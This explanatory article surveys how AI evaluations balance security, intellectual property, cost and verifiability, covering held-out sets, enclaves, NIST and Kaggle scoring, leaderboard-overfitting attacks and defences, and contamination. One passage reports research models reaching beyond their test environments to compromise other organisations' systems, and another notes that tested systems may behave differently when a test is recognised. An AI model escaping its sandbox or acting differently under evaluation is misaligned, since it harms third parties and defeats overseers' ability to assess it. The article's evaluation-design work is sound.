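# How AI evaluations are run: tradeoffs among security, intellectual property, cost and public verifiability

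## What an evaluation arrangement has to balance

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers, the organisations that build the models, test their own systems and increasingly let outsiders test them too. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes outside testing as part of the risk assessment that companies carry out before releasing a model. Many evaluations use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so that people can compare models. Every evaluation needs a model and a test, and these often belong to different organisations that would rather not share them. An evaluation arrangement is the set of rules and technology that determines who holds the model, who holds the test, where the test runs and what the parties publish.

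Suppose a government institute has written 1,000 questions about breaking into computer networks and kept both the questions and the answer key secret. A company has a new model on its own servers that it hasn't shown to anyone. The institute wants to know how many of the questions the model gets right. To test this, either the institute has to send its questions to the company's servers, where the company could read them, or the company has to send its model to the institute, which could copy it.

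OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, claims in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that one side or the other carried this risk in every AI evaluation until 2026. That is close to right for closed models, but too strong for models whose developers publish them in full, since an evaluator can download one and test it in private.

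### The parties and what they protect

The company's main asset is the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, put the cost of training the most advanced commercial models of the time at tens of millions of dollars. The company also guards its inference code (the software that runs the model), the model's architecture, its training methods and the details of its safeguards, which would help an attacker get round them. Some companies also hold a version of the model without safety training. An evaluator who wants to know the worst the model could do has good reason to ask for this version, but the company has to restrict access to it because it will answer harmful requests.

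The institute's obvious assets are its questions and answers, but its testing methods matter too. Bucknall and his co-authors explain why with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's cars carried software that recognised the official US test from signs such as steering position, speed and air pressure, and let the emission controls underperform the rest of the time. Bucknall and his co-authors suggest that the company could hardly have written this software without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer would not even need detection software, because it usually knows when a test is under way and it controls the system throughout.

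The evaluator, who runs the test, does not have to own the benchmark. In a 2026 trial, the research institute AVERI tested a Google model with questions that belonged to MLCommons, an industry consortium. According to *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), the evaluator's assets also include the code that scores and analyses the answers, which may contain trade secrets.

The public and regulators hold neither the model nor the test, but they have to decide whether to believe the result. Regulators may have some leverage. An EU code of practice, for instance, calls on its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. An evaluation can also affect people who have no say in how it is run. NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a US government report, gives the example of testing for discrimination in lending, which might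 require personal data about the loan applicants.

Bucknall and his co-authors use set notation to describe the conflict between the two main parties, the model's owner $M$ and the evaluator $E$. Let $P_M$ be the information that $M$ wants to keep from $E$, and $R_E$ the information that $E$ needs from $M$ for the evaluation. "Information" here includes access to models and datasets, and assurances about them. There is a privacy problem if the overlap $P_M \cap R_E$ contains anything. The problem is mutual if $P_E \cap R_M$, the information that $E$ wants to keep private but $M$ needs, contains something as well. In the institute's case, the first overlap might contain the version of the model without safety training, and the second might contain the test questions. The company has no need to read the questions, but it may want to monitor how the testers use its model to check that they stay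 within agreed bounds, and it would see the questions in the traffic.

### Contamination and depth of access

Contamination occurs when a model is exposed to test questions or answers before the test, usually through its training data. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, compare it to a student seeing the exam paper in advance, in which case the examiner learns very little from a perfect score. In an early sign of the problem, GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces but none of ten recent ones. Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, interpret the gap as a sign of memorisation. The sample is small, but a gap that wide is hard to attribute to chance.

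One defence is a held-out set, which is a set of test items that the evaluator keeps from developers. If a model does much better on the published items than on comparable held-out ones, contamination is a likely reason. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a Canadian government guide, warns that a small held-out set gives limited protection, because developers can generate material similar to the released items and train on it.

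Even unpublished questions reach the developer if the model runs on the developer's machines. Outsiders usually use such a model through an API, which lets them send inputs and receive outputs without getting the weights. Human exam candidates forget most of what they read and rarely pass it on, but each API call gives the model's operator the full text of the question, which the operator may log.

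Evaluators distinguish three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they send inputs and see only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Charnock et al. also count limited further training on the evaluator's own data as grey-box. White-box access gives full use of the model's internals, including further training of any kind the evaluator chooses. A developer can offer many of the same tools through an API while keeping the weights on its servers, so white-box access doesn't require giving evaluators the weights.

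Deeper access allows better tests. With next-word probabilities, an evaluator can estimate a success rate directly, whereas a black-box tester has to ask the same question many times and average the results. Working on the model's internals can reveal dangerous abilities that extensive questioning had missed. Deeper access also carries more risk, because a skilled outsider can use next-word probabilities to work out parts of the model's architecture. How much access is enough depends on what the evaluator wants to know. According to NTIA, access to inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates unlawfully. One organisation that wrote to the agency argued that an auditor who wants to know what a thief could do with a stolen model needs the same access as the thief.

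### Security, intellectual property, cost and verifiability

Security covers three kinds of harm: theft of the model, misuse of dangerous test content and leakage of answers. The institute's answer key is an example of dangerous content, since good answers about breaking into networks also teach people how to do it. Leaked answers do less visible damage by spoiling the test for every later model.

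Intellectual property includes the developer's model and the evaluator's test, both of which took investment to build. A single leak, such as the theft of a model's weights, can damage both security and intellectual property. But some leaks mainly damage one. If a competitor learns an architectural trick, the developer loses money but hardly anybody is endangered. A leaked intrusion manual may endanger a great many people even if its owner loses little. Leaks don't have to involve files, either. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several AI companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

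Cost means money, staff time and delay to a release. New benchmarks are expensive to build, and outside evaluators often have little money. *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies, recommends that they weigh the number of questions and repetitions against their budget. For the developer, the larger burden may be the staff time spent setting up safeguards, supervising evaluators and negotiating terms. Practice and recommendations differ most visibly on delay. The EU code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

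Public verifiability is how well people outside the test can check that a reported result is correct. It covers three questions, and an arrangement may do well on one but badly on another.

An evaluation arrangement needs a way to check that the model tested is the one being sold, because a developer could submit a cautious version for testing and sell a more compliant one. Bucknall and his co-authors propose giving each version an arbitrary identifier that reveals nothing about its design. That would help honest parties avoid mix-ups, but if the developer assigns the identifier, others have to trust that it is accurate unless something ties it to the weights. The forum post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* calls this check a nontrivial problem. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026*, run by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave it considerable attention, but the workshop's report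 says that proving which version of a model is running looks feasible with current methods.

Readers need to know whether the evaluator ran the test as described. A score depends on the wording of the prompts, the model's settings, the scoring method and the number of attempts, and ISED asks evaluators to report such details along with any ties to the developer. Readers must still trust whoever wrote the report unless they can repeat the test or rely on an independent witness. *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece by Holz in *Science*, describes a case where they could do neither. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that research models reached beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting it, but observes that nobody outside could discover, reproduce or verify what had happened.

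A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. The institute's 1,000 questions might measure how much a model has read about network intrusion rather than its ability to carry one out. Even perfect proof that the right model took the right test would not resolve that doubt. Truong and his co-authors propose a partial way to let outsiders examine a benchmark's validity without seeing its questions. They would keep its content (questions, answer key, scoring rules) private and publish its design (what the test is meant to measure, and the evidence that it does). Outsiders could then criticise the reasoning behind the test, but they could not find errors in the answer key.

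### Who holds what

Most AI evaluations today use one of five arrangements. The fifth uses an enclave, a part of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that the machine's operator cannot read it.

| Arrangement | Model | Questions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Developer, or everyone if the weights are public | Everyone | Everyone |
| Published with protections | Developer, or everyone if the weights are public | Anyone who follows the access rules | Anyone who follows the access rules, or the benchmark owner alone |
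| Privately held | Developer, or the benchmark owner if it receives a copy | Benchmark owner, and the developer's servers if the model runs there | Benchmark owner |
| Controlled access to the model | Developer | Evaluator, and the developer's servers once the test begins | Evaluator |
| Enclave | Developer, with an encrypted copy in the enclave | Evaluator, with an encrypted copy in the enclave | Evaluator, with an encrypted copy in the enclave if scoring happens there |

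### Where the values collide

The institute's cheapest option is to send its questions through the company's API. The weights stay with the company and the test can start quickly, but the questions reach the company's servers as readable text, and the institute has to rely on a promise that nobody will log them. Some developers sell a service with no data retention, but Bucknall and his co-authors doubt that a customer could verify it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes what such a check may require. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers to see whether anyone would use them. Someone did, and OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts on to many providers, disconnected three of those providers. They were small hosting firms, so the episode is not evidence that a leading developer would read the institute's questions,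 but it does show that a customer can learn of a breach only by setting a trap.

If the institute instead asked for the weights, its questions would be safe, but the company's most valuable property would sit on machines it doesn't own, which the institute would have to pay to secure. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received an unencrypted copy of a leading model's weights in order to protect a benchmark. Much of the reason is bargaining power, since most outside evaluations are voluntary and a company that dislikes the terms can walk away.

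Setting aside the danger of the content, the institute could also publish part of its test. If it released 900 questions and held out 100, outsiders could inspect most of the test, but the uncontaminated part of the score would be much less precise. ISED gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range to expect from other sets of similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. On all 1,000 questions, the same score would give a range of about 81% to 85%. The institute could restore that precision and still let outsiders inspect the published questions by writing another 900 secret ones, but this would cost more.

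Giving evaluators more time also involves a tradeoff. In twenty business days, they can build tests for the particular model and rerun the ones that failed. But this delays the release, and if the company keeps changing the model in the meantime, the version the institute tested may no longer be the one the public gets. Keeping methods secret from the company can also limit what evaluators find. After an outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic's staff wrote that they could have helped the auditors find more if they had known how the audit would work.

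Some of these conflicts come from the computers now in use. Scoring a model requires bringing the questions and the weights together in one computation, but neither owner has to read the other's property. In the set notation, the raw weights and the raw questions need not fall in either overlap. They become exposed because whoever operates an ordinary computer can read its memory. Enclaves remove much of that exposure. The 2026 trial with Google's model used one for a double-blind evaluation, in which the developer cannot see the questions and the evaluator cannot see the weights. Trask and his co-authors put the extra computation at less than 5% and name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck. A neutral intermediary whom both sides trust with everything could do a similar job without new technology, if the two sides could agree on one.

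Better hardware helps less with next-word probabilities, because the same numbers that make the evaluator's estimate more precise also reveal the architecture. A contract can forbid the evaluator to misuse them, and software might detect an attempt. Hardware cannot resolve the conflict between letting everyone check a question and keeping it unseen. The institute can publish questions it no longer uses, provided they are safe to publish, so that outsiders can check the old scores, but it will need new questions for the next model.

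## Hidden test sets and scoring servers, up to 2020

Before large language models, evaluators who wanted to keep a test unseen usually had entrants submit a working system or a list of its predictions. An operator then scored the submission on data that it kept private. NIST, the US standards agency, still takes in the whole system when it tests face recognition software. Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, developed a simpler version in which entrants submit only their predictions.

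### Handing over the system

Developers send NIST their trained models inside compiled software, which the agency can run but cannot easily read. NIST runs the software on its own computers, using photographs that developers never receive. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2021) reports results on six collections of these photographs, including police mugshots, immigration photos and pictures from traveller kiosks. In the main test, the software gets a new mugshot and has to find the same person in a gallery of 12 million people.

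NIST publishes the interface that the software must fit and a small set of validation images. The developer runs its software on these images, and NIST repeats the run to confirm that the outputs match, without revealing anything about the real test images. According to NIST's guidance for entrants, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), the software must not try to contact any server. If it does, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.

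The developer has to trust NIST with its model. Encryption protects the software on its way to the agency, but NIST has to decrypt it to run it. From then on, the developer relies on NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* (2021), in which the agency promises to treat submissions as proprietary, to use them only for the agreed tests and not to share them without permission. NIST doesn't have to trust the developer as much, because NIST controls the machines.

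The public gets unusually detailed results. With good portraits, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in close to 0.1% of searches, but on kiosk photos even the more accurate ones often had error rates above 20%. The agreement rules out anonymous entry, and a developer cannot withdraw once NIST has its software. This prevents the selective reporting that later affected Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for chatbots. But outsiders cannot rerun the test without the photographs, so they have to rely on NIST's competence and its lack of a commercial stake in the outcome. They also learn less about products on sale than they might think, because developers may submit software that is not commercially available, and Grother and his co-authors describe most of what they tested as prototypes from company laboratories.

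Taxpayers bear most of the cost. Entry to NIST's 2024 video test was free, according to *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, and a US intelligence research agency paid for part of the work. Developers pay their own engineers to fit the software to the interface. NIST stopped searching galleries that held several photos of each person because the searches took too much computing power. It accepts one submission per developer every four months, partly to save computing power and partly to slow tuning to the test data. The programme continues under a new name. In October 2026, NIST began requiring newcomers to the gallery search to show a minimum accuracy at the simpler task of comparing two photos (Singal 2026, *NIST sets new accuracy threshold for entry into 1:N face recognition evaluation*).

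### Handing over the answers

Kaggle can score a model without having access to it. Entrants download training examples with the correct labels and test examples without them, then upload a predicted label for every test example. A server compares the predictions with the hidden labels. Kaggle randomly divides the test examples into a public and a private part without telling entrants which examples are in which. A leaderboard shows scores on the public part throughout the competition, while scores on the private part decide the winner and stay hidden until the end. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) studied a competition on judging the quality of photos, which had 3,600 public and 8,400 private test examples and drew 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams.

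This protects the developer's property better than NIST's method does, but it exposes more of the test, because entrants hold all the inputs. The operator has to trust that they didn't label the inputs by hand. Entrants have to trust the operator to keep the labels secret and to score everyone alike. The organisation behind a competition supplies the data and often prize money, and entrants pay for their own computing. Comparing two lists of labels costs almost nothing, so Kaggle can score far more submissions than NIST, but entrants can learn a little about the hidden labels from each score.

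### How repeated scoring wears out a test

Suppose a test has $n$ questions, drawn at random from a large pool of similar ones, and a system's true accuracy is its accuracy on the whole pool. If the developer fixed the system before the test, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that the measured accuracy misses the true one by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}$. For $k$ systems, all fixed in advance, the chance that at least one score misses by that much is at most $k$ times as large. Setting this chance equal to $\delta$ and solving for the error gives

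$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2k/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 questions and $\delta = 0.05$, the error is at most about 4.3 percentage points for one system and 7.3 points for 1,000 systems. The limit grows slowly with the number of systems because $k$ appears inside a logarithm.

The calculation fails when an entrant uses earlier scores to choose later submissions. On a test of 1,000 yes/no questions, an entrant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 500 answer sheets filled in at random. Each sheet gets about half the questions right, typically a dozen or so more or fewer than 500. Whenever a sheet scores below half, the entrant flips every answer on it, which puts it above half. The sheets then average $\frac{1}{2} + 1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, where $n$ is the number of questions, or about 51.3%.

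The entrant then answers each question by majority vote among the 500 sheets. On a typical question about 256 sheets are right, with a standard deviation of about 11, and the vote succeeds if more than 250 are. The expected accuracy of the final sheet is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{2k}{\pi n}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. For $k = 500$ and $n = 1{,}000$ this is about 71%. On new questions the same entrant would get 50%. The leaderboard is wrong by 21 points, three times the error that the formula allows for 501 systems fixed in advance.

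Blum and Hardt described a version of this attack that discards the low-scoring sheets instead of flipping them, and proved that its advantage grows in proportion to $\sqrt{k/n}$. They also simulated it on 12,000 labels, using 4,000 for the public leaderboard. The final sheet scored well on those 4,000 but no better than chance on the other 8,000. Limiting submissions helps against this attack, but guarding the answer key doesn't, because the attacker never sees an answer. At NIST's rate of three submissions a year, one developer would need more than 160 years to make 500.

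### Giving away less with each score

Blum and Hardt proposed a remedy called the Ladder. The operator picks a step size, say one percentage point. If a submission beats the previous best score by more than that step, the operator announces the new score, rounded to a multiple of the step. Otherwise the operator repeats the old best score, so the entrant learns only that the submission was not a clear improvement. Most of the random sheets in the attack would reveal almost nothing.

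The proof works by counting the different submissions an entrant could make. If the step size is $\eta$, a score between 0 and 1 can improve at most about $1/\eta$ times, so a short list of the improvements and when they came describes all the feedback an entrant gets. An entrant's strategy can therefore lead to only a limited number of different submissions, and the formula for systems fixed in advance can cover all of them at once. With a well-chosen step size, the error in the best score is at most of order $(\ln(kn)/n)^{1/3}$, which again depends on the number of submissions, $k$, only through a logarithm.

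The guarantee has to be restricted to the best score so far. Earlier results had shown, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no efficient method can accurately score many more than $n^2$ submissions if entrants use previous scores to choose them. The Ladder avoids that limit by not scoring most submissions.

The guarantee is also weak for small tests. With 1,000 questions and 500 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound allows an error of up to about 35 points at 95% confidence, even with the best step size. This is more than the attack achieves without any defence. Lowering the bound to about 7 points takes around 100,000 questions. In their simulation, the Ladder's error was much smaller than the bound and within the range expected from chance alone. But *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a vulnerability that leads to severe overfitting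 (scores that fit the particular test items and don't carry over to new ones) when the Ladder is used with a small test set.

The other remedy, the reusable holdout, adds noise. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) presents an algorithm called Thresholdout that controls an analyst's access to a held-out set. When the analyst asks for a model's accuracy, the algorithm computes it on both the training data and the held-out set. If the two numbers roughly agree, it returns the training figure, which the analyst could have worked out alone. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the held-out figure with some noise added and deducts one unit from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

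The noise provides differential privacy, a guarantee that changing any single held-out item would barely alter the probability of any answer. An analyst therefore learns almost nothing about individual items and cannot tune a model to them. The privacy loss is at most $2B/(\sigma n)$, where $B$ is the budget and $\sigma$ the amount of noise, so a larger budget requires more items or noisier answers. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) gives a limit on overfitted queries proportional to the square of the held-out set's size. Unlike the Ladder, the algorithm answers every question until the budget runs out. But it needs the training data for comparison, so it suits a laboratory with one shared dataset better than a programme like NIST's, where each developer trains on its own photographs.

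Both remedies date from a time when most leaderboards reported a single score. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) show that the Ladder's protection weakens when a benchmark reports many scores. A submission can be the best under some weighting of the criteria without being the best overall, so more submissions receive feedback. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions.

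Allouah and Duchi tried an attack on four language-model benchmarks, each with several tasks. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker falsely took first place in 49% of trials on average. This rose to 95% when the leaderboard also revealed the task-by-task scores of every submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task. The attacks used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem occurs in ordinary development.

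### How much overfitting there was

Kaggle entrants got no feedback from private scores until a competition closed, so comparing private and public scores is a direct check on whether entrants tuned their systems to the public part of the test set. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) made this comparison for 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. Such tuning should have made public scores systematically higher than private ones. The paper found little sign of this. The evidence was less clear among the top submissions, but any effect was typically below one percentage point of accuracy.

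The competitions with large gaps mostly had other faults. One asked entrants to decode brain recordings from seven people, and the organisers had divided the data by person instead of at random, so the public and private parts differed systematically. Another had 400 public examples and only 100 private ones.

*Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes a contest on detecting the Higgs boson in which one team deliberately adjusted its settings, semi-automatically, to raise its public score. The team led the public leaderboard but finished eighth. Scores near the top were close, so a small amount of overfitting could lower a team's rank by several places.

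Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, studied CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image benchmarks that researchers had used for almost ten years. The correct labels were public, so these tests had less protection than Kaggle's. The team followed the original procedures as closely as it could to build new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Models' accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet set.

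Recht and his co-authors argue that drops of that size don't prove overfitting. They divide the drop into three parts: random error, a difference in difficulty between the old and new images, and the effect of tuning to the old test. Random error explains only about one point on ImageNet. To separate the other two, they compared many models. The best models tended to lose less, whereas tuning should have made later models lose more, because they had more opportunity to benefit from years of it. The leading CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a much older method fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each point gained on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test, and the ranking hardly changed.

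A difference in difficulty can also account for the size of the drop. For ImageNet, the team paid workers to judge whether each image showed the object it was supposed to show. When the new images matched the old ones in how often workers approved them, the models' average accuracy was 12 points lower than on the original test set. When the team kept only the images that workers approved most often, it was 2 points higher. Recht and his co-authors concede that they can't rule out tuning that inflated every model's score by the same amount. The Kaggle study controls better for difficulty, because a random split makes the two sets of questions equally hard.

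Reusing test sets did much less harm in practice than in the worst case, for several reasons. Researchers tend to act on a result only when it clearly beats the previous best, and, as Blum and Hardt pointed out, anyone who does this is in effect running the Ladder. Models also resemble each other, and *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) argues that testing a thousand models that make similar mistakes causes less overfitting to the test set than testing a thousand unrelated ones. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives both explanations but expresses doubt that they are complete. The number of possible answers also matters. Flipping every answer on a low-scoring sheet works perfectly with yes/no questions, but learning that a picture doesn't show a cat reveals little when there are a thousand alternatives.

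Roelofs and her co-authors even question whether limiting reuse of a test makes results more reliable at all. Their data can't settle this, because Kaggle restricted how often people could submit. Entrants also knew the private score would decide the prize, so they had little to gain from inflating their public scores. A company that can advertise its public score has a stronger reason to inflate it.

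### Whether to keep the criteria secret as well

Economists have modeled how people respond when they know exactly what earns a reward. Truong and colleagues apply two of these models to AI benchmarks, treating the developer as the person rewarded and the benchmark's owner as the person who sets the terms of the reward.

In the model of Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), a principal pays an agent to work on two tasks, and the agent knows better than the principal which one is easier. Suppose a benchmark gives equal weight to mathematics and to refusing dangerous requests, and a developer finds mathematics easier to improve. The developer will put all its effort into mathematics, although the benchmark's owner wants both to improve. The owner could instead announce that a coin toss after the test will decide which task counts. The average weights stay the same, so a developer that cares only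 about its average reward will still work only on mathematics, but one that dislikes risk will work on both tasks in case the toss selects refusals.

Ederer and his co-authors show that such a scheme can beat the best open one if the agent has this private knowledge and is averse to risk. However, it exposes the agent to a risk that an open scheme would not. The case for secrecy is also stronger when the principal badly needs both tasks done. It is far from obvious whether large AI companies are risk-averse in this sense, since a company that does badly on one benchmark can advertise another.

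Braverman and Garg (2020) consider people who can pay to change how they look to a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects them. They measure efficiency as the accuracy of the decisions minus what people spend to change how they look, and show that the most efficient rule has to involve chance. Suppose that passing a test is worth 100 units to a developer and that raising the score by gaming costs 3 units per point. With a firm pass mark of 70, a developer whose system scores 60 will spend 30 units to pass. If instead each extra point raises the chance of passing by two percentage points, a point is worth only 2 units, less than it costs, so developers have no reason to game the test. However, some good systems will fail by chance.

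The examiner must also be able to commit to the lottery. Once nobody is gaming the test, a firm pass mark would give more accurate decisions, but if developers expect the examiner to return to one, they will start gaming the test again. Truong and his co-authors suggest that a hidden test set that keeps changing could supply the randomness, but it would supply little. Drawing a fresh 1,000 questions usually moves a score by no more than about three points either way, whereas the lottery in this example spreads the pass mark over 50 points.

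Both arguments for secrecy are weaker when the effort that raises the score also improves the system. NIST tells developers which kinds of photographs it uses and how it measures errors, and its reports show that matches become less reliable as the years between two photos increase. A developer that responds by training on pictures taken decades apart will score higher and have better software. Hiding the criterion would only have delayed that improvement. The photographs themselves should still be secret, because memorising them would raise the score without helping customers. NIST publishes the criteria and keeps the images secret, a combination that Truong et al. recommend for AI benchmarks generally. It works as long as doing the job well is the easiest way to score well, unlike at Volkswagen, where recognising the emissions test was cheaper than building a cleaner car.

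## Fully published benchmarks and leaked answers, 2018 to 2026

Unlike NIST, the owners of many of the best-known language model benchmarks put the questions, answer key and scoring code online for anyone to download. Truong and colleagues credit public benchmarks with speeding up research, citing GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018 on which models came close to the maximum score within a year. But publication makes contamination more likely.

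### What publication makes possible

HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an unusually complete example of a fully published benchmark. Stanford researchers released it in 2022 after testing 30 models on 42 kinds of task, and they publish the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring. Someone who doubts a score can look up the questions the model got wrong, judge whether the marking was fair and run the test again. A small group that can't afford to write its own test can use this one. Developers can keep their weights private, because HELM's questions can be sent through an API, but the benchmark's owner keeps none of the test secret.

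Publishing an evaluation lets outsiders find mistakes in it. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report finding one in the LM Evaluation Harness, an open-source program for running benchmarks. They gave it the official solutions to MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and it marked only about 70% of them correct. They worked with the program's developers to fix the fault, and warn that some scores from before August 2025 may be wrong.

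Mistakes like this can make a model look much less capable than it is. CORE-Bench tests whether an AI system can reproduce the results of published research. On Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, automatic marking gave Claude Opus 4.5 a score of 77.8%, but marking by hand raised it to 95.5%, and the Princeton team declared the benchmark solved. Errors can also favour the model. A program that did nothing passed 38% of the original airline tasks in TAU-bench, a customer-service test.

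It is less clear how common such faults are. Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs* describes a statistical search by Koyejo and Truong through thousands of benchmarks, which found as many as one in twenty invalid. The forum post *Every benchmark is broken* proposes treating benchmarks like open-source software, letting anyone report errors or submit corrections. Some outsiders already check benchmarks unasked. ForkLog's *Errors Found in OpenAI's Blockchain Benchmark* reports that the security firm OpenZeppelin audited an OpenAI test on flaws in blockchain programs and found methodological errors and contamination. In October 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI started a programme of benchmark reviews, announced in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026).

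Two groups can run the same test and get different scores, even when everything about it is public. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* attributes this to the many choices evaluators make at each stage. Rerunning the test under agreed conditions is the obvious way to settle a disagreement, but it has become expensive.

### The price of running a test again

A well-funded university could afford to run HELM. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), testing one commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926 in API fees, and the whole evaluation cost roughly $100,000. Later researchers got nearly the same ranking with a hundredth of the computing or less, because the differences between models showed up in a small share of the questions.

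Tests of agents are harder to shrink. An agent is a model that uses tools such as a web browser to work through a task in many steps, and a scaffold is the software that connects the model to those tools. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 task attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, used the leaderboard's data to calculate the cost of running one agent through a whole benchmark once.

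| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces research results | 45 | $66 | $510 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that require web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Repairs software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

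The median cost of running one agent on all seven of the leaderboard's benchmarks that Ndzomga priced is about $800. A university department can afford that for one agent, but probably not for every new model, and the expensive models are usually the ones people most want to check. The scaffold also affects the cost. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold scored 42% for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another scored 40% for $1,577. These figures may be unreliable, because *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) found inconsistent cost accounting in the leaderboard's data.

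These prices cover a single attempt at each task, but agents' results vary between attempts. Hugging Face cites a TAU-bench case in which performance fell from 60% on one attempt to 25% when measured by consistency across eight attempts. Running the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000.

Ndzomga saves money by dropping tasks that nearly every agent solves or nearly every agent fails. If a share $p$ of agents solves a task, the information it gives about an agent's ability is proportional to $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half of them succeed and less than 0.05 when 95% do. Keeping only tasks with success rates between 30% and 70% removed 44% to 70% of the work and largely preserved the ranking of agents. Predictions of their actual scores were much less accurate, especially for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. The method is therefore more useful to a buyer choosing between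 two agents than to a regulator checking whether a model has passed a fixed threshold. Someone also has to pay for full runs first to identify the tasks of medium difficulty.

Falling prices may not solve the problem, because evaluators usually want to test the newest models. Stewart reports an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance drops about 13-fold a year, which may make it cheap to repeat last year's result. But *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models produce so much more text while they reason. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, paid $3.76 per task to run Claude Fable 5.1 at maximum effort, 20% more than for the previous version. The next setting down cost $2.72 per task and scored one point lower.

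The Princeton team has paused adding new models to its leaderboard while it studies how reliable agents are. Foundations and university programmes fund the project, and OpenAI and Google gave it API credits for testing their models. This is a sensible way to pay for the work, but it makes an outside check on these companies depend partly on their support.

Even a well-funded evaluator can't repeat a test if the model is no longer available. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the weights behind an API without telling customers, and that services that route requests to several providers may supply differently compressed versions of a model under one name. A second evaluator who gets a lower score can't tell whether the first made a mistake or tested a different version. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was at the top of the Artificial Analysis (2026) index but was unavailable,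 so outsiders could not repeat its result. Models with public weights don't have this problem, since an evaluator can keep a copy.

### How answers reach a model

The simplest way for a test to get into training data is through a web crawl, in which a developer collects billions of pages and some of them contain the test. Those pages may have only the questions, or they may also have the answers, which is worse. More copies appear as people quote questions in papers, discuss them in forums and publish records of test runs. To slow this down, the Princeton team encrypts its records, and Epoch AI requires visitors to prove they are human before viewing its records.

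A test can also leak without anyone copying it. If its questions come from public material, such as old exams or software fixes, a developer may train on that material without ever seeing the benchmark. Removing the benchmark's files from the training data doesn't remove the material the questions came from.

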